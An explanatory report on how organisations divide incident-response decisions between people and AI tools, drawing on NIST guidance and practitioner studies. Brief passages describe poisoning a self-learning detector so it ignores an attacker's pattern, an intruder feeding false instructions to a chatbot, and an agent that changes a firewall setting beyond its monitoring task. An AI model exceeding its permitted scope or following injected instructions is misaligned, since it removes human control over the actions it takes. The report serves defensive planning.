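# Human decisions in AI-assisted cybersecurity incident response

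## Incident response, the NIST framework and kinds of AI assistance

Incident response is the work an organisation does to find and stop an attack on its computer systems or data, remove the attacker, restore the systems and tell the people who need to know. Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort warnings, search records and draft reports, and in some cases to act without waiting for a person. How much control people should keep depends on the decision, because one incident involves many decisions and a mistake does far more harm in some than in others.

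The standard American guide to incident response is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an "event" as anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login or a software update. An "incident" is much narrower. The guide uses the definition from a 2014 US law, which covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. Ransomware is an incident, and so is a phishing email that leads to a stolen account and then to fraud. A strange login may or may not be one, so somebody has to investigate it.

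### What a security operations centre does

That job usually falls to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and starts the response. Laptops, servers, mail systems and cloud services produce logs. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers the logs, links related entries and raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious. Analysts then work through the alerts. Some organisations employ their own analysts, others pay an outside provider, and many do both. The term "SOC" is loosely defined. *SoK* (Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on incident response, cites earlier work that set out to define a SOC because the field had no uniform definition.

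No team could read everything in the logs. Nelson and colleagues therefore recommend technical filters that reduce the events to a subset that people can view and analyse, and they want organisations to tune their monitoring until false alarms and missed attacks both fall to an acceptable level. Software thus affects what analysts see even before any newer form of AI is introduced, because an attack that the filter drops never reaches a person.

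### An incident from alert to lessons learned

In an invented but ordinary case, an employee in the accounts department types her password into a fake login page. That night someone logs in as her from a country where the firm has no staff, installs a remote-access program on her laptop and starts copying files from a shared drive. The SIEM links the login to the copying and raises an alert.

An analyst triages the alert, deciding whether to close or investigate it, and how urgently. The analyst might check whether the account's user is travelling and whether the account has done this before. If the answers fit the organisation's written criteria for an incident, the analyst declares one, and the organisation may name an incident lead to run the response. The lead has to rank it against other current incidents. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival, and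 suggest weighing factors such as how critical the affected system is, what data the attacker has touched, how far the attack has progressed and how recoverable the damage is.

The next step is containment, which stops the attack from spreading. The responders isolate the laptop from the network and disable the account. If they also want to cut off the shared drive, they need to involve its owner, who may know that tonight's payroll run depends on it. The decision to shut down a critical service may go to an executive with authority over actions of that size.

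Meanwhile, other responders work out what happened, in what order and through which weakness, and search other machines for traces of the same intruder. If the search is superficial, the attack can continue on systems that nobody is watching. The responders record their own actions as they go. They may also keep a chain of custody, which is a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. Few organisations do this for every incident, because most malware cases never lead to a prosecution.

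The next step is eradication, in which the team deletes the remote-access program, closes the hole that let the attacker in and removes any other foothold. During recovery, staff check the backups for signs of compromise before using them, restore the files, and ask the system owner to confirm that everything works. A lawyer works out which customers or regulators the firm must notify and by when. The press office may have to answer journalists, and human resources gets involved if the culprit is an employee. The case closes with an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned.

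Real incidents are less orderly. Recovery can begin while the response is still under way, and responders have to return to containment if they discover even one more infected machine.

### Decision points and the gathering of information

A decision point is a moment in the response when a person or system must commit to one of several courses of action. In the accounts case, decision points occur when the analyst declares an incident, when the team disables the account, and when it puts the restored drive back into service. Nelson and colleagues call evaluating overall risk and ranking incidents "perhaps the most critical decision points".

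Gathering information comes before each of these and has less serious consequences. An analyst who looks up the employee's login history ten times, or looks up the wrong employee, loses only a few minutes. Disabling the account locks the employee out of her work and alerts the intruder that someone has noticed. Much of what AI does in a SOC is gathering information, which is one reason a claim that "AI handles" some share of incident response is hard to interpret without knowing who made which decisions.

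Gathering information and committing to a course of action sometimes overlap. A summary of two hundred log entries leaves most of them out, and anyone who relies on it to make a decision accepts that selection, usually without seeing it. Responders also occasionally let an intruder continue inside a monitored, isolated environment to collect more evidence. Nelson and colleagues tell them to consult the legal department first, because the attacker could gain further access or break into other systems during the delay.

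### The six functions and Revision 3 of the NIST guide

NIST (2024) also publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, a list of security outcomes that any organisation can aim for. It groups them under six functions:

- **Govern:** the organisation sets, communicates and monitors its strategy, expectations and policy for cybersecurity risk, including who has authority to do what.
- **Identify:** it understands its current risks, which requires knowing its equipment, data, people and suppliers.
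- **Protect:** it uses safeguards, such as access controls, training and backups.
- **Detect:** it finds and analyses possible attacks and compromises.
- **Respond:** it acts on an incident that it has detected.
- **Recover:** it restores the systems and operations that the incident affected.

The incident guide, SP 800-61, is a separate and older publication. Its second revision, published in August 2012, described a four-phase cycle in which the lessons of one incident informed preparation for the next. Nelson and colleagues dropped this cycle in Revision 3, published in April 2025, because incidents had changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. A separate team could handle them intermittently and review them afterwards. Incidents are now frequent and recovery can take weeks or months, so organisations that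 wait until the end to identify lessons do so too late.

Revision 3 is a "community profile", meaning a version of the CSF with priorities and advice for one purpose, in this case incident response. The old phases map onto the functions like this:

| Phase in Revision 2 | CSF 2.0 functions in Revision 3 |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect, with the Improvement part of Identify |
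| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond and Recover, with the Improvement part of Identify |
| Post-incident activity | The Improvement part of Identify |

Govern, Identify and Protect count as preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover as the response. Improvement runs alongside all six. This division slightly simplifies the framework, since NIST lists Govern both among the functions that help prevent and prepare for incidents and among those that help discover and manage them. The double listing makes sense when considering AI, because an organisation decides under Govern who may shut down a server, and that decision matters during an attack.

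Each entry in the profile has a priority. A recommendation is something an organisation should do, while a consideration is something it should think about doing. For containment, Nelson and colleagues list automatic action by security software as a consideration, but they recommend letting incident handlers choose and perform containment actions by hand, instead of or alongside the automatic ones.

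NIST wrote Revision 3 of SP 800-61 without assuming that defenders use AI. Nelson (2026) says so in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, a set of slides from May 2026 in which he considers whether the guide needs new material. He lists three roles that AI can have in an incident: victim or target, deceiver, and force-multiplier for either attackers or defenders. His example of a force-multiplier for defenders is intrusion detection. Revision 3 still describes the work of incident response well, but NIST did not design it to specify which parts of that work a machine should do.

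### Four kinds of automation

"AI" in a SOC can refer to quite different technologies, and vendors have little reason to use the word carefully. This section distinguishes four kinds, the first of which involves no AI.

A **fixed playbook** is a sequence of response steps for a known type of incident. Nelson and colleagues use "playbook" for steps that people perform, but software can also run them on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms. An automated playbook receives a particular type of alert, with details such as the user name and device, and carries out the steps its author specified, such as opening a ticket, messaging the analyst or isolating a laptop. Because the same input always leads to the same steps, a playbook is easy to test but handles cases its author did not foresee poorly.

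A **machine-learning detector** assigns a score or label to records of activity, such as login times, file properties or volumes of data leaving the network. Its developers train it on past examples of attacks, or on a period of normal behaviour so that it can measure deviations from it. Somebody also has to choose the score that triggers an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. The detector can flag the night-time login in the accounts case, but it does not describe what the intruder did next.

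An **LLM assistant** uses a large language model, an AI model that reads and produces text, including logs, queries and code. The assistant receives a question in ordinary language and any material the analyst or the software attaches. It can reply with a summary of an alert, a search query, an explanation of a suspicious script or a draft of the report. The analyst decides what to ask and what to do with each answer, which can be fluent but wrong. The answers affect a system only if a person acts on them.

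An **AI agent** connects an LLM to tools. It takes a goal, such as "investigate this alert", and a set of permissions. The model generates a first step, perhaps a search of the login records. Other software runs the search and returns the result, and the model generates the next step based on that result. This repeats until the model reaches a conclusion or a limit. The agent produces a finding, a record of the steps that led to it and, if the permissions allow, changes to real systems. Because no one has written the sequence in advance, an agent can keep investigating an unusual case where a playbook would stop, but no one can list beforehand everything it might do.

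Products mix these freely. A detector's score can start a playbook, one step of which asks an LLM for a summary.

### Approval, supervision and full autonomy

What a system can do is a separate matter from what an organisation lets it do alone. Consider one action, disabling the account of the employee whose password the attacker stole. (Nelson and colleagues list this under eradication; responders who do it early, to cut an intruder off, are using it as containment.)

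Under **human approval**, or human-in-the-loop, the AI proposes disabling the account and shows its evidence, but the account stays open until a person accepts. If that person is asleep, the attacker keeps copying files, so whoever sets up the system has to decide what happens when nobody answers.

Under **human supervision**, or human-on-the-loop, the AI disables the account at once while a person watches and can stop or reverse the action. An attacker loses access in seconds, but if the login was innocent, the employee is locked out until the supervisor notices and restores access.

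Under **full autonomy**, the AI disables the account and no one is assigned to watch or reverse that action. The first person to learn of a mistake may be the employee, when she calls the help desk.

Any of the three arrangements can be used with any kind of automation that acts. For example, a simple playbook can run with full autonomy, and an organisation can make its most capable agent ask before every change. An organisation may also want different rules for different accounts. Supervision is useful only if the person can undo the action, which is mostly possible with an office worker's account. But some accounts belong to programs, and if the AI disables the one that runs payroll, switching it back on does not pay the people who missed their wages.

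### What guidance existed on how responders decide

In *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, written before LLM assistants existed, Spring and Illari (2018) looked for an established method for making decisions during incident analysis and did not find one. Such a method would be a natural standard for judging an AI system's choices.

They covered only collecting evidence, analysing it and reporting the results. Because confidentiality agreements cover much of what responders do, responders rarely publish it, so the two authors used professional standards as a baseline for what a competent practitioner should know. They searched the publications of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the International Organization for Standardization and FIRST, the global association of response teams. They also added three documents from the US intelligence community and followed the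 references in what they found. With a cut-off of July 2017, the search produced 29 relevant documents.

Spring and Illari found plenty of advice on how to carry out a given task, and plenty for managers. Between the two, they found no adequate guidance for investigators on which technique or tool to choose in a particular situation and why, when a few pieces of evidence justify a broader conclusion, or what to report so that others have reason to believe it. They criticise NIST in particular for urging analysts to be methodical without supplying a method. Revision 2 of SP 800-61, a document of some 70 pages, gave about three pages to analysis and two to prioritisation and general decision-making, a subject that almost no other document covered at all. A CIA textbook on reasoning gave explicit instructions, but they were so general that they could apply to almost any contest with an adversary.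 Some of the best descriptions of how an investigator thinks were case studies from 1988 and 1992, written before authors began to withhold their methods for fear that attackers would read them.

This evidence concerns published guidance, and the paper does not conclude that responders were struggling. It describes incident analysis as a trade that people learn by apprenticeship, and says that small groups of analysts had probably developed sound habits for these problems. Its search also left out containment and recovery, so the finding may not apply to those decisions. According to the paper, software at the time did almost all of the monitoring, people did almost all of the analysis, reporting and recovery, and the two shared detection and the collection of evidence. LLMs and agents are now being used for the work that people did almost entirely themselves, which is also the work with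 the least written guidance.

Later work has not obviously filled the gaps. Nelson and colleagues removed the detailed instructions from Revision 3 because, they said, practice changes too often and varies too much for one fixed document. Biege and colleagues analysed the 105 studies that met their standards, out of 457 publications, and found no unified framework for what the field knows. However, their review covered what influences an organisation's response in general and excluded studies solely about detection, analysis or recovery. An organisation that asks an AI system to rank its incidents or interpret its evidence will therefore find little published method for checking the answers, and must rely largely on the judgement of its own experienced analysts, who may never have had to write that judgement down.

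## How AI help is divided among the six NIST functions

NIST's incident guide does not specify which parts of the work a machine should do, but NIST has started to address this in other documents. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through the 106 outcomes in the CSF and notes what AI changes about them. The document (NIST IR 8596) is a community profile like Revision 3 of SP 800-61, but it covers AI instead of incident response.

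It is an early version. NIST published it in December 2025 as an "initial preliminary draft" and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft during 2026. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, says that the comment period has closed and gives the status as reviewing comments. (The page now has "SI" in the title where the draft had "AI".)

### Defending with AI and protecting AI

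The draft has three "focus areas", and only one of them is about using AI for defence. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, including their models, prompts and training data. "Defend" covers AI that helps a security team do its work. "Thwart" covers preparing for attackers who use AI. In the accounts case, an AI-written phishing message would fall under Thwart, and software that links the odd login to the copying of files would fall under Defend. If the intruder used the stolen account to feed false instructions to the firm's chatbot, that would fall under Secure.

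The areas overlap because a defensive AI tool is also a system that someone can attack. Megas and colleagues give the example of a detector that keeps learning from daily network activity. An attacker works out what sets off the alarm and sets it off repeatedly, while leaving the network intact. The detector learns to treat the pattern as a false alarm, so the attacker can later use it without alerting the operators. Megas and colleagues suggest forbidding this kind of continuous learning or validating the data that the detector learns from.

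For Defend, the draft lists examples under four headings: mission assurance, prediction, investigation and analysis, and response. These headings don't match the six functions. Recovery planning, for instance, comes under mission assurance. The tables after the list are organised by function and give each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) for each focus area. A high priority means an organisation should attend to the outcome early. The priorities don't measure how well AI performs the task.

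### Govern: setting the AI's authority

Decisions under Govern about acceptable risk and who may do what require a lot of reading, and an LLM can do much of it. Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise laws and contracts, match similar requirements in different documents, flag defensive actions that would break the organisation's own rules, and restate technical risks in language that executives understand. The AI needs these texts as input, along with any written statement of how much risk the leadership accepts.

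NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (SP 1353, draft, August 2026) covers planning and reporting under the CSF, not live incidents. The sample prompt in its first example has a model compare an organisation's policies with the six categories under Govern and mark each category as aligned, partly aligned, misaligned or not addressed, with supporting evidence. The prompt instructs the model not to infer anything beyond the documents. This makes the output easier to check, since a reviewer can look up the evidence for each rating, but the model will miss unwritten customs, such as a night shift always phoning a particular engineer before touching a server.

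People still have to decide how much authority the AI gets. Megas and colleagues want a person to be responsible for whatever an AI system does, and they want organisations to identify the leaders who approve and oversee its defensive actions. Of the 31 outcomes under Govern, eight have the highest priority for Defend, including both outcomes on policy and two of the four on roles. In practice, their advice gives an organisation several things to settle in advance:

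- which actions the AI may take without asking, and on which accounts and systems;
- how confident the AI must be before anyone acts on its output;
- who answers for each kind of action;
- when someone should switch off the AI's freedom to act.

Setting a confidence threshold is harder than it looks, because a rule that the AI may act when it is "90% confident" means little until someone has checked how often it is right when it reports 90%.

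To review the arrangement later, the draft suggests measuring precision, recall and how often people override the AI. Precision is the share of the AI's alarms that turn out to be real attacks. Recall is the share of real attacks that it flags. If an AI flags 50 logins, 40 of which are malicious, and misses 10 other malicious ones, its precision and recall are both 80%. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the attacks that got through. Megas and colleagues warn that a score combining the two can hide the result that matters when an organisation cares much more about one kind of error.

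### Identify: inventories and risks

AI can help build the inventory that Identify requires by searching the network for data, labeling it, and picking out files that need special handling because a law protects them. It can also read large volumes of reports about attackers, connect information from different sources, and rank weaknesses so that staff fix the worst ones first. It needs network scans, equipment records, the files and their metadata, supplier lists and vulnerability reports, and will probably miss a forgotten server that appears in none of these.

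The inventory should include the defensive AI too. Megas and colleagues recommend recording models, agents, access keys and permissions, as well as the hardware the AI runs on. Knowing what hardware it has helps an organisation ensure it has enough capacity for defence and work out the extent of an incident more quickly.

People still have to decide which systems matter most and which risks the organisation will accept. An AI system may report that a server holds 4,000 payroll records and has twelve regular users, but the finance team knows that losing it for a day would be a minor problem early in the month and a serious one just before payday. Someone with authority over the budget then has to decide whether to pay for a second server or accept the risk.

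NIST gives two more sample prompts, which span all six functions but fit best here because they describe an organisation's overall position. One is for drafting a "current state profile", a table of what the organisation does now about each CSF outcome. The model reads policies, audit findings, scan results and interview notes, and labels each practice "strength", "partial" or "gap". It must then list the entries that are based on documented processes rather than observed practice. This list is useful because a policy may require quarterly backup tests even though nobody has restored a backup for a year.

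The other prompt is for drafting a "target state profile", a description of where the organisation wants to be. The model must flag any target that implies new tools, money or staff that the sources do not confirm. People still need to choose the target, because a model can describe an excellent security programme that the organisation cannot afford.

NIST says AI can cut the time needed to draft a current profile from weeks to hours, but its guide includes no timings. NIST used generative AI to produce the guide's sample documents, which describe a fictional bank. It says qualified people should always review AI output before an organisation uses it in a decision, and suggests comparing the results of several AI tools. Comparison may expose an error that only one tool makes, but it is less useful for finding mistakes in the source documents, because every tool receives the same ones.

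### Protect: access, playbooks and detection rules

For the Protect function, Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to flag unusual login activity that older rules might miss, to manage settings that have drifted from the approved configuration, and to create realistic training exercises for responders. The AI uses login histories, lists of permissions and the approved settings. People decide who should have access to what. Software can show that a clerk has not opened a folder for eleven months, but her manager may know she needs it for the annual audit.

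The draft also gives detailed advice on AI agents' own access. Each agent should have a unique identity and credentials, so that its actions are traceable, and only the permissions its role requires. Organisations should take the same precautions with agents as with privileged users, such as system administrators, who can change almost anything, and should review agents' permissions over time. They should also check an agent's identity with digital certificates so that a malicious tool cannot pose as one of their own. If an agent works through an analyst's account, an investigator reading the logs after an incident may be unable to tell whether the agent or the analyst deleted a file.

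Responders also prepare playbooks and detection rules before an attack, but they use the playbooks during Respond and the rules during Detect. Megas and colleagues list help with incident playbooks as an example for Defend. An LLM can draft a playbook from past incident reports, the inventory, the contact list and the organisation's policy. The team needs to rehearse the draft because it may name an engineer who has left or include a step that requires a password the night shift doesn't have. Someone must also decide which steps the software may run unattended.

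A detection rule defines the activity that triggers an alert in the SIEM. Suppose an analyst wants an alert whenever an account logs in from a new country and then copies many files. She describes this to an LLM and gives it the field names from the firm's logs, and the LLM writes the search. An engineer then runs the search on old logs, some from a known attack and some from ordinary weeks. If the rule catches the attack but also fires 40 times a day in ordinary weeks, raising the limit from 500 copied files to 2,000 might reduce that to two a day. But the rule would then miss an intruder who copies 1,500 files. Somebody who knows how many alerts the team can investigate has to choose the limit.

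Some mistakes in a detection rule are hard to spot by reading it. If the model uses a field name that does not exist in the firm's logs, the rule may run normally but never match anything. The team would see no alerts and might reasonably conclude that there had been no attacks. Testing the rule on a known attack would catch this error.

### Detect, Respond and Recover

In the Detect function, AI sorts alerts, compares current and past behaviour, and picks out the events that look most serious. It works from logs, threat reports and earlier cases. A person then decides whether the evidence amounts to an incident.

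During Respond, the AI suggests actions and drafts incident reports, and it can carry out actions such as a lockdown if it has permission. It needs the evidence from Detect, the inventory, the playbook and the limits set under Govern. Responders and system owners decide whether to take actions that would interrupt the business. Megas and colleagues note that some teams are experimenting with groups of agents that identify attacks together, act against them and check one another.

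In the Recover function, AI can propose which systems to restore first and draft messages to the people affected. It needs information about system dependencies, existing backups and the investigation's findings. The system owner decides when a system can go back into use.

### A stolen password in all six functions

Suppose the firm in the accounts case has an AI agent, and the shared drive the intruder reaches is on a file server. The firm's work begins months before the employee types her password into the fake page.

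Under Govern, the directors consider letting the agent disable accounts and disconnect servers at night. An LLM checks the proposal against the firm's contracts and finds that the firm has promised a client round-the-clock access to files on one server. The directors allow the agent to disable an ordinary employee's account, but require it to ask the on-call incident lead before disconnecting that server. Under Identify, AI labels the server's contents and marks a folder named "old" as unimportant. The finance manager corrects the label because the folder contains scans of passports.

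Under Protect, a review of permissions shows that 140 people can open the payroll folder and only twelve have done so this year. The manager removes access for most of the others. The employee whose password the attacker will steal works in accounting, so she keeps her access. The team also tests and installs a rule that raises an alert when an account logs in from a new country and copies more than 500 files in an hour.

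At 2:10 one morning the rule fires. As part of Detect, the agent finds no travel bookings for the employee and no company record of the device, and counts 900 copied files. Two minutes later it disables the account and messages the on-call lead. Disabling the account is the first action of Respond, and it happens before anyone has declared an incident. The directors effectively made this decision months ago, when they approved the rule. People making decisions under Govern often control the policy but give up control of individual cases.

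The agent also proposes disconnecting the file server. The lead sees that only one account is involved and that payroll runs at six. She declares an incident, isolates the employee's laptop and leaves the server running while a colleague watches it. Another lead might have disconnected the server, which would have been the better choice if the intruder had already stolen a second password.

For Recover, AI compares the server with the previous day's backup and lists 31 files that have changed. One contains suppliers' bank details. The comparison doesn't show which version is correct, so the finance manager telephones the suppliers to confirm the account numbers before anyone uses the file. A single altered number could send a payment to the attacker. Once the suppliers have answered, the manager agrees to put the drive back into normal use.

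### A proposal for choosing agents

The accounts firm used one agent for everything, but agents vary in how they work. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) proposes a method for matching types of agent to CSF 2.0 outcomes. The method uses the CSF, a list of agent properties (such as autonomy and the ability to learn or explain actions) and a classification of agents. The properties and types come from a review of 35 publications on agents in many fields, and Malatji used ChatGPT to sort the types into categories.

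The paper demonstrates the method with four types of agent. A reactive agent responds to a trigger immediately without planning ahead, much like a fixed playbook. A cognitive agent reasons through several steps before it acts. A hybrid agent combines a fast reactive layer with a slower planning layer, and a learning agent changes its behaviour in response to new data.

The method has six stages. An organisation breaks its security work into small tasks, matches agents' properties to the needs of each task, and compares the types of agent on that basis. It then chooses performance measures, builds and deploys the agents, and revises its choices using feedback from the people who work with the agents.

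Malatji matches the four agent types to the six functions in a grid, which describes what each type might contribute to every function. For Respond, a reactive agent can block an address or isolate a machine at once, with little foresight, while a cognitive agent can coordinate several steps and take long-term effects into account. This would suggest a reactive agent for disabling the employee's account and a more deliberate one for any decision about the server. The grid doesn't exclude any type from any function, however, so the organisation still has to choose between them.

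The paper also sets out four levels of autonomy:

| Level | How Malatji describes it | Nearest arrangement for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | People do the work without AI | None needed |
| Assisted | AI supplies information or automates particular tasks, and people remain responsible for the outcome | Human approval |
| Augmented | People and AI work as partners, with or without a person in the loop | Could be human approval or full autonomy |
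| Autonomous | AI carries out tasks without direct human intervention | Full autonomy |

Because human supervision has no level of its own, two firms could both describe their agents as "augmented" even if only one requires a person to accept every action. An organisation would still need to write down whether the AI needs approval before a particular action and who can undo it.

Malatji intends organisations to start with automated alerts and recommendations, then move up the levels as their confidence and resources grow. That seems sensible, although a firm could be ready for full autonomy on one action but not another.

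The testing involved no working agents. Malatji calls the grid a "conceptual validation", meaning that filling it in showed the concepts could fit together. This covered only the second and third stages, matching properties and comparing types. Malatji describes the mapping as reaching the CSF's detailed outcomes, but the published grid covers only the six functions. Malatji acknowledges that the framework "lacks empirical validation" and that it is still unknown, for example, how many false alarms an agent would raise or how fast it would respond in a real attack. The framework also leaves out budgets, organisational culture and whether staff are ready to work with agents.

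### Judgement instead of measurement

None of these three allocations is based on measurement. Megas and colleagues drew on published literature, a public workshop in April 2025 and three working sessions that August and September, and they call their choice of considerations and priorities a "subjective exercise". NIST describes its sample prompts as notional, and Malatji reasons from definitions of agents. Informed judgement is a reasonable way to list tasks that AI might do, but it cannot establish that AI ranks a firm's systems better than its staff do, or that the person asked to approve an action will notice when the AI is wrong.

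Megas and colleagues partly recognise this when they tell organisations to check that a defensive AI capability is mature enough for its purpose before deploying it. A firm could check this by running the AI on last year's alerts, without letting it act, and comparing its answers with what investigators eventually found. The result would apply to that firm's systems and that version of the AI, so the firm would have to repeat the test when either changed.

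The division of labour in the table fits NIST's examples. The last column gives arguments for leaving each decision to people, but the three documents do not test these arguments.

| Function | AI task | Human decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Summarise laws, contracts and policies; flag conflicts | What the AI may do alone, and who answers for it | The organisation is responsible for what its AI does |
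| Identify | Find and label equipment and data; rank weaknesses | Which systems matter most and which risks to accept | Staff know about deadlines and dependencies that the records omit |
| Protect | Flag unusual logins and unused access; draft playbooks and detection rules | Who keeps access, and which drafts go into use | A faulty rule can lock out staff, or miss attacks without anyone noticing |
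| Detect | Sort alerts and collect evidence | Whether an event is an incident | A missed attack continues, and a false alarm takes responders away from real ones |
| Respond | Suggest actions, carry out permitted ones and draft reports | Whether to interrupt the business | The cost depends on what the business needs at that moment, and some effects are irreversible |
| Recover | Propose an order for restoring systems; compare files with backups; draft messages | When a system can go back into use | The owner can check data against outside sources and knows what an error would cost |

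## Which decisions practitioners keep for humans

The reasons given so far for leaving decisions to people come from those who write frameworks. Researchers have also studied which decisions security practitioners would keep for humans and why, using interviews, a survey and an analysis of online discussions. Their findings cover opinions and self-reported habits, and none of the studies tested whether organisations respond to incidents better when humans make the decisions that practitioners want to keep.

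### Who the researchers asked

For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024. Sixteen were chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of an organisation's security, and the group did more planning and managing than hands-on work. The interviewers explained five levels of automation and asked the experts to choose a suitable level for each of their own tasks. Many of these choices were hypothetical, because the experts did not yet use AI for most of their daily work.

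*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who worked in the SOCs of 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six CISOs and SOC managers, and three red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses. Each participant listed possible uses for LLMs, placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. All 25 had used LLMs and had volunteered for a study about them, and most lived in Western Europe. The paper does not separate early interviews from late ones, so opinions about the models of January 2025 count as much as opinions about those of April 2026.

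In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed existing Reddit posts, which avoided the risk of an interviewer prompting opinions that people would not otherwise have offered. They collected 892 relevant posts from December 2022 to September 2025, all but 29 of them from one large cybersecurity forum. They could not verify anyone's job, and they note that Reddit users tend to be more interested in new technology than practitioners in general. They counted posts rather than people, so a talkative person could appear several times, although they removed replies that only repeated a point.

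Falowo and Bou Abdo (2025) report the survey in *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In September and October 2025, they collected 194 valid responses from US security professionals reached through LinkedIn and professional associations. They calculated that 140 responses would give a margin of error of about five percentage points, but that calculation requires a random sample, and their respondents chose to take part. It also assumed that about 10% of people would give a particular answer. If respondents split evenly on a question, the margin would be about seven points even with a random sample of 194.

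### The work that practitioners hand over

Participants in the study by Thurner and colleagues came up with 15 uses for LLMs. Those that scored high on both impact and feasibility mostly involved language, such as writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods). Participants found report writing tedious, and one engineer said that the quality of reports varied because analysts disliked writing them. Another engineer, who was testing LLM-written report text, was unsure whether it would be good enough for customers, but later told the researchers that it was in regular use.

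Most participants rejected LLMs for the core decisions in detection and analysis. About half could imagine an LLM finding anomalies in logs and raising alarms, but they rated this as hard to achieve. A red teamer objected that alarms should not depend on chance, since an LLM can give different answers to the same input. A CISO said the organisation produced millions of log entries a day, far too many to feed into a model. Participants also doubted that LLMs could decipher malware with deliberately scrambled code.

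Practitioners considered an LLM that compares a new alert with past ones feasible and useful for triage, as long as it assisted the analyst. Most did not want it to make the decision. Nobody in the study had such a tool with access to past incidents, and one analyst who had tried LLM triage without that access found the answers too generic for customers' particular systems. Practitioners were generally pessimistic about using LLMs for detection, but phishing was an exception. One SOC had built an LLM application to examine more than 300 emails that had got past its spam filter, and the analyst who described it was pleasantly surprised by the results.

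The Reddit posts show a similar difference between what people discuss and what they have adopted. Of the 325 posts that mentioned a use for LLMs, Nath and colleagues classified 139 as triage and incident response, more than any other use. But among posts about uses already adopted, 28% concerned scripts and search queries, 26% reports and documentation, 18% triage and response, and 6% threat analysis. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt LLMs first for work they control and can easily check. An analyst can run a script on test data before using it, but may be able to check a closed alert only by investigating it again.

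Who chooses the tool may matter too. Analysts often started using general tools such as ChatGPT on their own, for tasks they chose. Much of the interest in security products marketed as replacing the first stages of an analyst's work came from self-described managers. Organisations that buy these products usually connect them to their data and other security software, so an analyst who dislikes the results cannot simply stop using them.

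### How experts choose a level of autonomy

Roch and colleagues turned their experts' reasoning into a two-stage framework. In the first stage, an expert considers the task and how far to trust the AI. The expert judges whether the task suits a machine or a person better and how urgent it is. Trust depends on whether a person can oversee the AI, the expert's past experience with it, and whether its results and workings are transparent.

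The expert then uses these judgements to weigh benefit against risk and chooses one of five levels of autonomy. The benefit is whatever the organisation gains by using AI instead of a person, such as a response at three in the morning. The risk depends on how likely the AI is to make a mistake, how much damage the mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it.

| Level | When experts favoured it | Examples they gave | Nearest arrangement for human control |
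|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The task needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Summaries for risk management, draft policies | A person makes the decision |
| Human approval | The task suits AI and is not urgent, but a mistake could have far-reaching effects | Installing fixes and isolating systems in a major incident | Human approval |
| Human veto | The effects are far-reaching or hard to reverse | No clear example | Human supervision |
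| Execute and inform | The task is urgent, or someone can reverse or limit the effects | Simulated attacks to find weaknesses, firewall settings | Human supervision, if the person informed can reverse the action |
| Fully automated | The task is routine or has little impact | Distributing and checking user privileges, continuous monitoring | Full autonomy |

In the accounts case, the framework would favour letting the agent disable the employee's account at 2:12 in the morning. Comparing logins suits a machine, the intruder is copying files, and a wrong decision locks out one person whose access an administrator can restore. For the file server, the risk of interrupting payroll and breaking a promise to a client favours human approval, but the copying is just as urgent there, which is a reason to let the agent act. The framework identifies this conflict but has no weights or thresholds to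 resolve it.

Some of the examples also fit their levels poorly. The experts favoured human approval when time was not critical, yet they wanted it for isolating systems in a major incident. One of them noted that ransomware can break out less than an hour after the first infection. Veto was supposed to suit actions that are hard to reverse, but it helps only if someone can intervene before the action finishes, and the experts had trouble applying it to real tasks. They were also willing to automate user privileges, whereas the NIST draft leaves people to decide who should have access. These positions seem to conflict unless the software only applies rules that people have already set.

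The framework predates current agents. Roch and colleagues finished their interviews in January 2024, and Nath and colleagues date the wider arrival of LLM products for SOCs to around the middle of that year. The framework's factors still make sense. For example, whether someone can restore a disabled account does not depend on which model disabled it. The assignment of tasks to levels is more likely to be out of date, since it depends partly on how often the experts expected AI to make mistakes. Agents also make it harder to assign one level to a whole task. An agent with permission to monitor a network may decide to change a firewall setting, and monitoring the network and changing the setting may need different levels.

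### The dispute over automatic response

Practitioners disagree most clearly about whether AI should carry out a response. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that automated actions were too risky and questioned whether they were feasible. Another, with more than 20 years of experience, considered delay the greater risk. If the software locks the wrong account, this analyst said, it is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day.

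The two analysts may have had different actions in mind. A locked account is easy to restore, while a SOC manager in the same study worried about an LLM isolating a critical server or blocking a legitimate partner's domain. The analysts also worked in different settings. The cautious one worked for a provider that runs security for other organisations, so a mistake would interrupt a customer's business. The one who feared delay worked in an organisation's own SOC, where the person who can unlock the account may be a colleague nearby. The study does not establish that this explains their disagreement, but a rule that suits one of them might not suit the other.

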